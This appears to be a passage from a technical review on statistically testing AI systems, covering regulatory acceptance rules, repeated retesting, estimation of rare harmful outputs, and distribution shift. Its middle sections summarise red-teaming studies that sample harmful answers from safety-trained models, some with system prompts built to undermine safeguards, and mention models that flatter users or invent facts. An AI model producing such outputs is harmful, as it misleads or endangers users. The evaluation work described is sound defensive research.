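Knapp's method supports Klimas's case in one respect, because it allows variation as long as someone measures it. A vial that passes a camera twice produces two slightly different images, so even a deterministic classifier may accept it once and reject it once. The draft annex permits this because the two images are different inputs. It would exclude a model that varied by the same amount on identical images, although the risk to patients would be the same.

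A company could test a language model similarly by running it ten times on each of several hundred deviation reports with known risk ratings. But Klimas wants the test set to be "designed to expose failure", so the company would again have to reweight the results to estimate the failure rate in use.

### One error at every site

The comparison with human operators is weakest for errors that repeat. Suppose a company has 20 factories with one inspector each, and every inspector independently has a 5% chance of being unable to recognise a certain defect. On average, one factory in 20 has the problem. Now suppose a single model replaces all the inspectors and also has a 5% chance of this blind spot. The expected number of affected factories is still one, but the possible outcomes are very different:

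| | No factory affected | At least one affected | All 20 affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twenty independent inspectors | 36% | 64% | Practically never |
| One shared model | 95% | 5% | 5% |

A second check also helps less when the same model does it. Two independent inspectors would both have the blind spot only 0.25% of the time, whereas running the same model twice leaves the figure at 5%. Rerunning can catch errors that arise by chance, but not errors that the model makes every time. Klimas concedes that unexpected AI behaviour can be "more abrupt, more systemic, and harder to anticipate" than human error, and accepts that companies might still exclude such models from irreversible decisions to release a batch and from fully autonomous controls that lack a separate safeguard.

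A consultant's case in Pharmaceutical Online shows how such an error can get past reviewers. A drug company used an AI tool to propose a risk rating for each deviation, and its quality team approved the ratings one at a time. The tool had learned from a factory that made sterile products, but the company also used it at a packaging site. When a deviation didn't include familiar words such as "sterile", the tool rated it low or medium. Some of the packaging site's deviations should have been rated high, but each proposal looked reasonable by itself. The company noticed the pattern only when it compared several months of ratings by site.

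This is one client's experience, as told by its adviser, so it doesn't show how common the problem is, but it does show a weakness in how the draft treats human review. PIC/S would let a company test a model less if a person makes the final decision, provided the company monitors that person's training and consistency. But reviewers at the packaging site could have been perfectly consistent and still approved every wrong rating.

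Human errors are not fully independent either, since inspectors who learn from the same manual can miss the same defects. A company can also correct a shared model everywhere at once, while it has to retrain people individually. One thorough test can cover every site that uses the model if the test includes each site's inputs. A shared model should therefore have to meet a limit at each site and for each serious type of defect, as well as match people's average performance.

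### The American approach

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has taken part in the European work, and according to ISPE two FDA staff serve on the Annex 22 drafting group. IFPMA (2026), the international drug industry federation, notes that FDA has also made AI a priority in its programme on advanced drug manufacturing. In a 2025 draft, FDA proposed judging AI models that support regulatory decisions about drugs by their intended use, their influence on the decision and the consequences of an error. According to O'Conner, companies should compare people working with AI against people working alone, rather than evaluate the model in isolation.

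FDA's approach to AI in medical devices is more developed. Its January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled device software has no general ban on outputs that vary. It recommends that developers test on data kept separate from development, report results for relevant patient subgroups, measure how repeatable the outputs are, and give confidence intervals for their performance estimates. FDA doesn't set one confidence level or failure limit for every device, because the acceptable error depends on what the device does. A confidence interval becomes an acceptance bound only if the developer commits to a limit in advance, for example that the lower bound on a scanner's detection rate must exceed 90%.

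FDA also lets developers get future changes approved in advance through a predetermined change control plan, which it described in final guidance in December 2024. The developer lists the intended changes, explains how it will make and test them, and assesses their benefits and risks. If FDA authorises the plan, the developer can make those changes without a new submission. The plan resembles the design space in drug manufacturing, but a manufacturer can move within a design space without another validation test, while a device developer has to test each change against criteria in the plan and shouldn't release a change that doesn't meet them.

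This suits AI models that change often, but each update is another chance for a bad version to pass. Testing each of ten updates at 95% confidence does not give 95% confidence in all ten together.

### Retesting until a pass

A test at 95% confidence passes a system that is just outside the limit up to 5% of the time. If a developer tests ten unacceptable versions, each with an independent 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is

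$$1 - 0.95^{10} \approx 40\%$$

After 14 versions it is more than half. The developer can then present one clean test report with no record of the other attempts.

A model with varying outputs can fail a test and later pass it without any change to the model. A deterministic model that fails a test will fail it again on the same inputs. But a support assistant with a 2.5% rate of serious failures has a 5% chance of passing the 119-conversation test on every rerun. Ten reruns would again give it a 40% chance of passing at least once.

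Fixing the failures and reusing the same test can be worse. A developer who fixes the assistant only for the specific conversations it failed is likely to pass the next time, even if the assistant fails just as often in conversations outside the test. The 40% calculation no longer applies, because the new version's result isn't an independent draw. A developer who has seen the failures needs a fresh sample.

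The share of passing versions that are bad also depends on the quality of the versions tested. Suppose nine out of ten versions that a developer tests have a failure rate of 2.5%, and the tenth has a rate of 0.5%. About 5% of the bad versions and 55% of the good ones pass the 119-conversation test. Roughly 45% of the versions that pass are therefore bad, even though each test stays within its stated error rate.

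Drug companies have sometimes repeated a failed laboratory test until it passed, a practice known as testing into compliance. A US federal court rejected this practice in a 1993 case against Barr Laboratories. FDA's guidance on out-of-specification results tells laboratories to investigate a failure and to set the maximum number of retests in advance.

PIC/S applies part of this discipline to AI. Under the draft annex, companies would have to record which data they used for testing, when and how many times, and document, investigate and justify any failure to meet the criteria. These records would let an inspector see that a successful version followed nine failures. But the draft sets no limit on attempts and doesn't require stronger evidence from later ones.

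A developer can correct for repeated attempts by dividing the 5% among them. If the plan allows up to ten, each test has to use 99.5% confidence, which raises the smallest test of the support assistant from 119 conversations to 210. This keeps the chance of ever accepting an assistant with a true failure rate of 2.5% below 5%, provided every attempt uses new conversations. It also makes each test harder for good systems to pass. An assistant with a true failure rate of 0.5% would pass 35% of the time instead of 55%. A developer can avoid much of this added difficulty by finding and fixing faults with separate data and saving the acceptance test for a version that is ready.

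## Experiments that measure rare bad outputs

Repeating a single request within a test gives rare bad answers more chances to appear, while repeating the whole test gives an unacceptable system more chances to pass. Several research groups have used repeated requests, or calculations that replace them, to measure how often language models give harmful answers to requests they normally refuse. Most of these methods produce an estimate, a forecast or a lower bound, but an acceptance test needs an upper bound on that rate.

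### One answer or ten thousand

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, gave 313 harmful requests to five safety-trained open models. The requests came from a public benchmark, with nothing added to get past a refusal. For each request, the team took one answer by greedy decoding and drew 10,000 answers at temperature 1. An automated judge scored every answer from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25, and the team counted scores of 0.75 or more as harmful. The table gives the share of requests with at least one harmful answer.

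| Model | One greedy answer | 10,000 sampled answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The ranking of the models also depended on the number of answers sampled per request. With few answers per request, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B, but with 1,000 it gave harmful answers to more. A buyer who compared the two on a few answers per request could have picked the wrong one.

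The 74.0% is the share of requests that got at least one harmful answer in 10,000 tries, not a failure rate, so it rises with more answers per request. A request that gets a harmful answer once in 10,000 tries on average has a 63% chance of being counted after 10,000 answers and a 95% chance after 30,000.

The judge's false alarms add up in the same way, but the Olmo result suggests they were rare. The judge flagged at least one answer for only 17.9% of requests. If false alarms were equally likely on every request, the judge wrongly flagged at most about two in every 100,000 of Olmo's answers.

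### Importance sampling

Drawing 10,000 answers to every request is expensive. Importance sampling draws fewer answers, but takes them from a modified version of the model that fails more often, and then corrects for the modification. Let $p(x)$ be the probability that the original model gives answer $x$, and $q(x)$ the probability that the modified version gives it. Let $h(x)$ be 1 if the answer is harmful and 0 otherwise. With $k$ answers from the modified version, the estimated failure rate for the request is

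$$\hat{r} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,h(x_i)$$

Suppose the original model answers a request harmfully 0.1% of the time and the modified version 50% of the time. If every harmful answer is 500 times as likely in the modified version, each one gets a weight of 1/500. A sample of 1,000 answers from the modified version contains about 500 harmful ones, so the estimate is 500 × 1/500 / 1,000, which is the correct 0.1%. Its standard error is about 3% of the estimate. A sample of 1,000 answers from the original model would contain one harmful answer on average and none at all 37% of the time. Reaching the same precision with the original model would take about a million answers.

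Real weights vary from answer to answer, so the reduction in samples is smaller. Angell and colleagues matched the results of plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples. They also used the method to measure how often two models flattered the user or invented facts when asked harmless but leading questions. The method had a larger advantage over plain sampling for flattery, which was the rarer of the two behaviours.

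The team could check the method only where plain sampling gave a usable estimate, so the comparison left out requests for which 10,000 plain samples contained no harmful answer. Ten harmful answers in 10,000 give an estimate of 0.1%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.048% to 0.18%. For one request to Phi-4, importance sampling gave a probability of five in a trillion, which is too small to confirm by plain sampling.

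The estimate is correct on average if the modified version can produce every harmful answer that the original can. A single estimate can still be badly wrong if the modified version produces some of them only rarely. Suppose the original's 0.1% consists of two kinds of harmful answer:

| | Original model | Modified version | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| First kind | 0.01% | 50% | 0.0002 |
| Second kind | 0.09% | 0.001% | 90 |

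In 99% of tests with 1,000 samples, the second kind never appears. The tester then reports about 0.01%, a tenth of the true rate, with an apparent standard error of only 3%. In the other 1% of tests, a single answer of the second kind raises the estimate to about 9%. The estimate is correct on average, but almost every test makes the model look safer than it is.

A stronger modification makes harmful answers more common but also less like the original model's, which increases the variance of the weights. Angell and colleagues chose the modified version with the lowest expected error on a tenth of the requests and used it for all of them, so the estimate could be poor for a request whose harmful answers are of a different kind. Their method also requires access to the model's parameters, and they tested it only on single questions to models that don't reason at length before answering.

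The Clopper-Pearson formula doesn't apply to weighted answers, so a tester who needs a guaranteed upper bound has to draw some answers from the original model and calculate the bound from those alone. That bound holds regardless of what the modified version misses. Importance sampling reduces the number of answers needed for an estimate, but this bound still requires as many answers from the original model as an ordinary test.

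### Forecasting from the riskiest requests

Importance sampling measures the risk of one request at a time. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to predict the risk of requests that nobody had tested. They had a model write 100,000 requests for information about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics, then calculated how likely four Claude models were to give a bad answer to each request. In most of the experiments, the bad answer was one fixed sentence that stood in for harmful answers in general, so the team could compute its probability from the token probabilities, without sampling.

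The forecast uses only the riskiest requests in the test. If a request has probability $p$ of getting the bad answer, its score is

$$\psi = -\ln(-\ln p)$$

Let $Q(n)$ be the score that only one request in $n$ exceeds. For large $n$, Jones and colleagues assume a straight-line relation:

$$\ln\frac{1}{n} = a\,Q(n) + b$$

The method fits $a$ and $b$ to the ten highest scores in the test and extends the line to a larger $n$. The assumption that the line is straight comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, in which the largest values from many kinds of distribution follow one of three patterns. One of these, the Gumbel distribution, produces the straight line.

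Suppose a test has 1,000 requests. One request in 100 has a probability of at least $10^{-6}$, and the riskiest has $10^{-4}$. Going from 100 requests to 1,000 has divided the exponent by 1.5, from 6 to 4. On a straight line, each further tenfold increase divides it by 1.5 again:

| Number of requests | Highest probability of a bad answer | |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | $10^{-6}$ | Measured |
| 1,000 | $10^{-4}$ | Measured |
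| 10,000 | $10^{-2.67}$, or 0.2% | Forecast |
| 100,000 | $10^{-1.78}$, or 1.7% | Forecast |

No request in the test would get the bad answer more than once in 10,000 tries, but the riskiest of 100,000 requests is forecast to get it about once in 60 tries, or 1.7% of the time. This forecast is sensitive to chance: it would be 6.4% if the riskiest request in the test had a probability of $10^{-3.5}$, and 0.3% if it had a probability of $10^{-4.5}$. Fitting ten points instead of two reduces this sensitivity but doesn't remove it.

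When Jones and colleagues used 900 requests to predict the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all combinations of test size, deployment size and model, the share was 72%, and the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. Given that average, the 28% of forecasts outside the factor of ten must have missed by more than three orders of magnitude on average.

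Across the same combinations, 34% of forecasts were too low, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. This is still well above the 5% allowed for an upper bound at 95% confidence. To use the forecasts as a pass criterion, a developer would have to add a safety margin and show from earlier forecasts that the margin was large enough.

Using one fixed sentence also leaves out other wordings of the same information. In a smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, the team sampled answers and counted those that contained a key term. The forecasts of the highest probability were off by only 0.17 orders of magnitude on average, and were right about whether it would exceed 50% in three cases out of four.

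The riskiest request isn't the only concern. If $n$ requests have probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_n$ of getting the bad answer, the chance that at least one of them gets it is

$$1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i)$$

If each of 100,000 requests has a one in 100,000 chance of producing a bad output, the chance of at least one bad output is 63%. Jones and colleagues also forecast this combined risk from tests of 1,000 requests, with an average error of 1.3 orders of magnitude.

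All of these forecasts assume that test and deployment requests come from the same distribution and differ only in number. The experiments met this condition because the same model wrote both sets from the same instructions. In deployment, people rephrase requests after a refusal, and new kinds of use appear. Jones and colleagues suggest building tests from past usage or a small trial release, but they did not study how accurate the forecasts remain when the distribution changes. They also extrapolated by at most three orders of magnitude, while going from 1,000 test requests to a billion uses would require six.

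### Proven bounds for one prompt

For a fixed prompt, a tester with access to the token probabilities can prove a lower bound on the failure rate instead of estimating one, so the bound needs no confidence level. The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the prompt and the tokens before it. If a search finds distinct harmful answers whose probabilities add up to $L$, the failure rate for that prompt is at least $L$, however the search found them.

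Nazeri and colleagues built a search that favours continuations likely to turn harmful. In one test, they ran it on a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, with a budget of 1,000 generated tokens, temperature 1 and only the ten most likely tokens considered at each step. The search proved that the failure rate was at least $4.25 \times 10^{-7}$, or one in 2.4 million. Plain sampling with the same budget found no harmful answers, which gave a 95% interval from zero to 5.2%. Taken together, these results mean the true rate could be anywhere between one in 2.4 million and about one in 20.

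A lower bound like this can reject a model but can't accept it. It shows that the model breaks any limit stricter than one in 2.4 million for that prompt. It gives no support for a looser limit such as 2.5%, because the unexplored branches may contain many more harmful answers. If the search had found nothing, the lower bound would have been zero, which is true of a perfect model and of a dangerous one alike. With a lower bound $L$, an upper bound $U$ and a limit $\delta$, the decision is:

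| Result | Decision |
|---|---|
| $L > \delta$ | Reject, because the failure rate is certainly above the limit |
| $U \le \delta$ | Accept, because the failure rate is at or below the limit |
| Neither | Undecided |

*BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) computes both a lower and an upper bound on the failure rate. At the start, all the probability is unresolved. At each step, the program takes the most likely unfinished answer and runs the model once to get the probability of every possible next token. When an answer is complete, the judge decides whether it is acceptable. Suppose acceptable answers add up to 90% of the probability, failures to 3%, and unresolved text to 7%. The failure rate is then between 3% and 10%, so the model fails a 2.5% limit and passes a 10% limit, but the result is inconclusive for a 5% limit.

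The team tested five open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters on three kinds of failure: disclosing real email addresses, writing insecure code and producing toxic text. Each of the 300 prompts per task combined a request with a system prompt written to undermine the model's safeguards. The limit was a failure probability of 10%, and answers could be at most 16 or 32 tokens long. In a 2026 revision, Wadhwa and colleagues also ran their own implementation of Nazeri and colleagues' search on 50 prompts per task, with the same budget per prompt:

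| Task and model | BEAVER: rejected / accepted / undecided | Nazeri and colleagues' search: rejected / accepted / undecided |
|---|---|---|
| Insecure code, Qwen3-4B | 19 / 10 / 21 | 12 / 0 / 38 |
| Insecure code, Gemma-3-12B | 18 / 11 / 21 | 13 / 0 / 37 |
| Toxic text, Qwen3-4B | 8 / 22 / 20 | 6 / 0 / 44 |
| Toxic text, Gemma-3-12B | 47 / 0 / 3 | 20 / 0 / 30 |

The search accepted no prompts because it computes no upper bound, so it would accept none even for a perfectly safe model. The comparison also used a 10% limit, but Nazeri and colleagues designed their method for much rarer failures.

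Acceptance is difficult for BEAVER too. A model can word a harmless answer in a huge number of ways, each improbable, so much of the probability stays unresolved. On the insecure-code prompts for Qwen3-4B, an average of 25% of the probability was unresolved after about 1,160 runs of the model per prompt. Five times as many runs reduced this to 15%. To accept a prompt under a 2.5% limit, BEAVER would have to reduce the unresolved share to 2.5% or less, which is even harder for longer answers.

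Sampling can support acceptance with much less computation if the tester needs only 95% confidence instead of proof. Generating 119 answers of 32 tokens each takes about 3,800 model runs, and if no answer fails, the upper bound on the failure probability for that prompt is 2.5%. Wadhwa and colleagues report that BEAVER rejected up to 7.6 times as many prompts as a sampling method. But that method also had to prove its bounds by adding up the probabilities of distinct answers, so the result doesn't show that BEAVER outperforms an ordinary Clopper-Pearson test.

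Even a proven bound depends on the conditions of the run. Two identical BEAVER runs disagreed on three to six prompts out of 300 because the served token probabilities changed slightly, as they do when a server rounds differently. The settings matter more, and switching to greedy decoding reduced the number of insecure-code prompts that Qwen3-4B failed from 103 to 85.

To generalise from single prompts, Wadhwa and colleagues drew their 300 prompts at random from a larger set and calculated a confidence interval for the share that BEAVER rejects. For toxic text from Qwen3-4B, it rejected 54 prompts, which gives a 95% interval from 13.8% to 22.8%. The 13.8% is also a valid lower bound on the true share of risky prompts, but the 22.8% is not a valid upper bound, because BEAVER left another 104 prompts undecided and any of them might be risky. Counting all of those as risky gives a one-sided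 95% upper bound of about 58%.

### Accepting code when samples agree

Repeated sampling can also be used to decide whether to accept a single output. In *Eliminating Hallucination-Induced Errors in LLM Code Generation with Functional Clustering*, Ravuri and Amarasinghe (2025) tested this on LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of competitive programming problems. For each task, they drew 50 programs from GPT-4o and 50 from Claude 3 Haiku. They ran every program on test inputs that GPT-4o had written without stating the correct outputs, then grouped the programs that gave the same outputs on every input. If the largest group contained a large enough share of the programs, they returned one program from it. Otherwise, they gave no answer.

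The filter is based on the idea that correct programs behave alike however they are written, while random mistakes make programs behave differently from one another. Without the filter, about 65% of programs were wrong. With one threshold, the researchers cut the error rate of the returned programs to 2% while answering about 37% of the tasks. With a stricter threshold, they saw no errors and answered 15.6% of the tasks, or about 33 of 212.

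The thresholds were chosen after it was known which answers were wrong, so the stricter one has no errors by construction. Even if that threshold had been fixed in advance, 33 correct answers with no errors would give an upper bound of 8.7% on the error rate. To support a limit of 2.5%, the method would have to return 119 correct programs and no wrong ones on new tasks, which would take about 760 tasks if it answered 15.6% of them.

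Ravuri and Amarasinghe also give a formula for the risk of a false acceptance. Suppose programs with a certain behaviour make up a share $C$ of everything the model would write, and the threshold $\tau$ is higher than $C$. The chance that they reach the threshold in $n$ samples is at most

$$\exp\left[-n\left(\tau\ln\frac{\tau}{C} + (1-\tau)\ln\frac{1-\tau}{1-C}\right)\right]$$

With 100 samples and a threshold of 57%, the method has at most a 0.3% chance of accepting a wrong program that the model writes 40% of the time. But if the model writes the same wrong program 90% of the time, the method will almost always accept it. The formula limits the chance of mistaking inconsistent behaviour for consistent behaviour, but it doesn't measure whether the behaviour is correct.

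GPT-4o's programs agreed on a wrong solution in four tasks from HumanEval, the set of 164 short problems that Ortin also used. One task was to sort a list of integers by the sum of their digits, with no instructions for handling minus signs. The intended rule makes only the first digit of a negative number negative, so the digits of −12 sum to −1 + 2 = 1. Most of the programs used a different rule. After the researchers added a clarifying sentence to each of the four tasks, the programs agreed on correct solutions.

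On LiveCodeBench, the largest group ignored a stated constraint in 14 tasks and used an unsuitable algorithm in 17. Without those 31 tasks, the method could answer 43.1% of tasks with no errors, up from 15.6%. Ravuri and Amarasinghe attribute the remaining errors to misunderstood prompts, although using an unsuitable algorithm is different from misunderstanding a prompt.

If GPT-4o overlooks an unusual case both when it writes code and when it writes test inputs, correct and incorrect programs will end up in the same group. Drawing programs from several models gives some protection against this. Even with random inputs, two programs that differ on 1% of cases will match on a set of 50 about 60% of the time.

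The method also needs tasks with a single correct output, and the researchers excluded seven tasks that had several correct outputs. A billing assistant's replies have no single correct wording, so a judge would have to decide whether two replies give the same advice.

### From a fixed prompt to a deployed service

None of these experiments measured how often each request occurs in use. Suppose one request in 10,000 is harmful and the model answers such requests harmfully once in 1,000 tries. The overall rate is then one in 10 million, or 100 harmful answers a day at a billion requests a day. The failure rate depends on what counts as one demand as well as on the model. A user who sends the same harmful request 1,000 times has a 63% chance of getting at least one harmful answer. An operator who worries about such users should treat the whole series of attempts as one demand and set a separate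 limit for it.

A service also surrounds the model with other software, such as an output filter. A filter that only blocks answers can't increase the number of harmful ones that reach users, so an upper bound for the model alone still holds with the filter, given the same prompt and settings. A lower bound might not hold, because the filter may block the harmful answers that the search found. Neither bound applies if the system prompt or the retrieved documents change.

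Outside testers can't use importance sampling or the tree searches on a model whose provider withholds its weights and token probabilities. The provider could use these methods on its own models to find faults and reject weak versions early. Accepting the service as users receive it still requires an ordinary test of the complete system, with demands drawn from the operational profile.

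## Evidence on changed inputs, users and model versions

The same assistant can have different failure rates for different groups of users, because the rate depends on the operational profile, which is the mix of demands they make. If it fails on 1% of routine demands and 10% of unusual ones, its overall rate is 1.45% for a group whose demands are 95% routine and 4.6% for a group whose demands are only 60% routine. It would meet a 2.5% limit for the first group but not the second, since it exceeds that limit once more than one in six demands are unusual.

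A distribution shift is a difference between the demands or conditions tested and those met in use. The example shows a covariate shift, in which the mix of demands changes but each demand keeps its own failure rate. In a conditional shift, the same demand becomes more or less likely to fail, for example because the provider has updated the model. A tester can correct for a covariate shift by finding out what people ask, but a conditional shift requires someone to judge new answers.

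### One model, different users

*A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) assessed four commercial models and examined how much the assumed mix of tasks affects the estimates for two of them, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The method, HIP-LLM, uses Bayesian statistics to estimate a success rate for each kind of task, then weights the rates by how often a user needs each kind. The assessor gives a range of prior beliefs, so the method produces a range of estimates.

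The comparison used two reading tests: BoolQ, which has yes/no questions about short passages, and RACE-H, which has multiple-choice questions at high-school level. GPT-4o got 90.9% right on BoolQ but only 55.2% on RACE-H, while Sonnet 4.5 got 90.0% and 84.0%. Weighting these scores by the three mixes in the study gives the following success rates, along with the chance of ten correct answers in a row:

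| Share of RACE-H questions | GPT-4o | Ten in a row | Sonnet 4.5 | Ten in a row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 87.3% | 26% | 89.4% | 33% |
| 51.7% | 72.4% | 4% | 86.9% | 25% |
| 90% | 58.8% | 0.5% | 84.6% | 19% |

The mix of these two tests barely affects Sonnet 4.5's overall success rate, because it does about equally well on both. But it solved fewer than half of the programming tasks in the same study. The researchers weighted the datasets by size, so reading tasks made up 85% of the total. With those weights, Sonnet's success rate is about 81%. For a user whose tasks are 85% programming, the same scores give about 54%.

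HIP-LLM also treats the weights as known. Its band reflects limited data and uncertain prior beliefs, but not uncertainty about how people will use the model. For GPT-4o, uncertainty about use could easily be the largest of the three.

### Three ways to correct a bound

The most direct correction is to reweight the test results. If $w_i$ is the share of a result's kind of demand in use divided by its share in the test, and $y_i$ is 1 for a failure and 0 for a success, the estimated failure rate in use is

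$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,y_i$$

Suppose a tester ran 1,000 conversations, 950 routine and 50 unusual, and now expects 60% to be routine and 40% unusual. Each routine result gets a weight of 0.63 and each unusual one a weight of 8. The weighted estimate of the failure rate is correct on average, but it depends heavily on the 50 unusual conversations, where a single failure moves it by 0.8 percentage points.

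The usual measure of this loss is Kish's effective sample size, which Lou and Luo (2026), in *Weighted Bayesian Conformal Prediction*, derive for reweighted tests:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

Here it is about 279. The real loss is greater, because the heavily weighted conversations are also the ones most likely to fail. The estimate's standard error is 1.7 percentage points, about what 150 conversations drawn from the new mix would give.

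Reweighting requires that the test cover every kind of demand and that the tester know the mix in use. It also assumes that the system still fails on each kind as often as it did in the test.

If the mix of demands is unknown, the tester can bound the failure rate for each kind separately. If every upper bound is below the limit, any mix of those kinds also meets the limit. For a 2.5% limit, this requires at least 119 conversations of each kind and a system whose failure rate is below the limit for every kind. The assistant above cannot meet that requirement because it fails on 10% of unusual demands.

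Separate bounds are still useful for such a system because they show which mixes of conversations are acceptable. Suppose the tester sees 10 failures in 1,000 routine conversations and 40 in 400 unusual ones. The upper bounds on the failure rates are 1.8% and about 13%, each at 97.5% confidence, so both hold together with at least 95% confidence. The overall failure rate is then below 2.5% as long as unusual conversations make up no more than about 6% of use. An operator can check that share without judging any more answers.

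In their braking example, Levy and Perl use similar arithmetic to divide an allowed failure rate among conditions such as glare and scratched lenses, according to how often each occurs, so a rare condition can have a looser limit. For the assistant, failure limits of 1.5% on routine demands and 20% on unusual ones satisfy a 2.5% total limit when 95% of demands are routine. If only 60% were routine, the same limits would allow a total failure rate of 8.9%.

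The last correction makes no assumption about which demands fail. If $P(d)$ is the frequency of demand $d$ in the test and $Q(d)$ its frequency in use, the total-variation distance between them is

$$d_{\text{TV}} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_d |P(d) - Q(d)|$$

This is the share of demands that would have to be replaced to turn one mix into the other. In the worst case, the demands removed never failed and the ones added always do, so the failure rate rises by the whole distance:

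$$\text{failure rate in use} \le \text{failure rate in test} + d_{\text{TV}}$$

A distance of 0.05 raises an upper bound of 0.1% to 5.1%. The 0.1% bound requires about 3,000 conversations without a failure, and a million more would still leave the corrected bound above 5%.

The correction is often far too cautious. In the opening example the distance is 0.35, so the correction raises 1.45% to 36.45%, although the true rate is 4.6%. If the tester knows that every kind of demand fails between 1% and 10% of the time, the rate can rise by at most 0.35 × 9, or 3.15 percentage points, which equals the actual rise in the example. Lou and Luo similarly prove that the error from reweighting with inaccurate weights is at most the inaccuracy of the weights multiplied by the variation in failure rates between inputs. Rough weights are therefore good enough for a system that performs about equally well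 on all inputs.

Measuring the distance is the main difficulty. Nearly every conversation is unique, so comparing exact texts would put the distance close to 1 even for two samples from the same customers. Grouping conversations into classes gives a usable figure, but it misses any change within a class.

### Weighted conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns a model's probabilities into a set of possible answers that contains the correct one at a chosen rate, such as 90%. A failure here is a set that leaves out the correct answer. Suppose a tester has 99 calibration questions with known answers:

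1. For each question, the tester subtracts the model's probability for the correct answer from 1. A high score means the model considered the correct answer unlikely.
2. The tester sorts the scores and takes the 90th smallest as the threshold.
3. For a new question, the method returns every answer whose score is at or below the threshold. If the threshold is 0.8, that means every answer with a probability of at least 20%.

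If the new question comes from the same source as the others, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it falls within the first 90 places 90% of the time. Like the prediction limit for the next conversation's score, this 90% rate is an average over many calibration sets, and one unlucky set can give a lower rate. The method can also reach its target by returning long lists of answers, so the tester has to check their length.

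The weighted version corrects for covariate shift. Each calibration question gets a weight $r_i$, its frequency in use divided by its frequency in the calibration set, and counts for a share

$$\frac{r_i}{\sum_j r_j + r_{\text{new}}}$$

of the total. The new question's own weight, $r_{\text{new}}$, counts as an infinitely high score. The threshold is the score that 90% of the total weight lies at or below. With exact weights and no conditional shift, the 90% guarantee holds again.

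In practice, the tester has to estimate the weights, commonly by training a classifier to tell calibration prompts from prompts in use. If the two samples are the same size and the classifier gives a prompt an 80% chance of coming from use, the prompt's weight is 80/20, or 4. For text, these weights can become extreme. With 99 calibration questions of weight 1, a new question with a weight above 11 makes the threshold infinite, so the method returns every possible answer, a set that is certain to contain the correct one but is useless.

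*Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by replacing the new question's weight with the largest weight in the calibration set. It also converts each prompt into 384 numbers that represent its meaning, which makes the weights easier to estimate. The paper tests 16 open models on MMLU questions in 17 subjects, calibrating on one subject and testing on another for all 272 ordered pairs.

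With ordinary conformal prediction and a 90% coverage target, every model fell well below 90% on some pairs, and several missed the target on more than half of all pairs, sometimes only slightly. Weighting raised every model's median coverage and made large shortfalls less common, with only modestly larger prediction sets, but some pairs still missed the target. The weighted method guarantees coverage of 90% minus a term based on total-variation distance, which nobody can calculate without correct answers from the new subject.

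### How much the weights help

In *PromptShift-CRC*, Opoku and Banahene (2026) found much less benefit from weighting, in a setting where the system learns after each prompt whether it failed. It can then adjust its target failure rate $\alpha_t$ as it goes:

$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma\,(\alpha - \text{err}_t)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the target failure rate, $\gamma$ is a step size, and $\text{err}_t$ is 1 after a failure and 0 otherwise, so each failure makes the system more cautious. With a 10% target and a step size of 0.05, the average failure rate over 1,000 prompts is always within 1.9 percentage points of the target, whatever weights the method gives to past prompts. The long-run failure rate therefore doesn't measure how good the weights are.

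Opoku and Banahene looked instead at failures just after a shift, using small models and several public datasets. Giving more weight to similar past prompts changed the average failure rate by at most 0.55 percentage points compared with a simple moving window with equally tight thresholds. An existing method without similarity weights did as well or better in most settings.

The two studies are consistent, because Lin and colleagues compared weighting against no correction. Weighting seems to help until outcomes from use are available, and to add little after that. An acceptance test before release has no such outcomes, so it has to rely on weights, which are hardest to trust when the shift is large.

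In *Certify or Refuse*, Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026) examine when a tester can make a guarantee with estimated weights. They consider a question-answering system that may decline questions but must answer a minimum share of them and keep errors among those answers below a limit. They prove that if the tester knows only a maximum for the weights, no method works for every possible shift, however large the samples. A guarantee becomes possible if the tester divides the demands into classes in advance and the shift changes only how common each class is.

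Even then, Liu and colleagues' method certifies far less often when it has to estimate the weights. In simulations of 1,024 settings, it certified 583 with the exact weights and 8 with estimated weights, and made no wrong certifications in either case. A standard weighted conformal method, which isn't designed to guarantee both requirements, violated them significantly too often in 40 settings. When Liu and colleagues calibrated their method on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia articles, and applied the result to NewsQA, a set of questions about news stories, it did not certify the system.

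A refusal like this is useful because the alternative can be false confidence. In Lou and Luo's experiments, methods that ignored the shift missed their target more often as the calibration set grew. More calibration data from before the shift narrows the uncertainty around the old failure rate rather than the new one.

### When only the settings change

Weights based on prompts can't correct for a change in the system itself. Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026), in *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, kept the models and tasks fixed and changed only the temperature and the numerical precision. They tested eight small models in 12 configurations, combining four temperatures with three levels of precision. The table shows how often the sets contained the correct answer at four-bit precision and a temperature of 0.5, averaged over the eight models. The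 target was 90%.

| Dataset | Calibrated on the same settings | Average of the 11 other settings | Worst of the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro, difficult exam questions | 90.2% | 63.9% | 50.8% |
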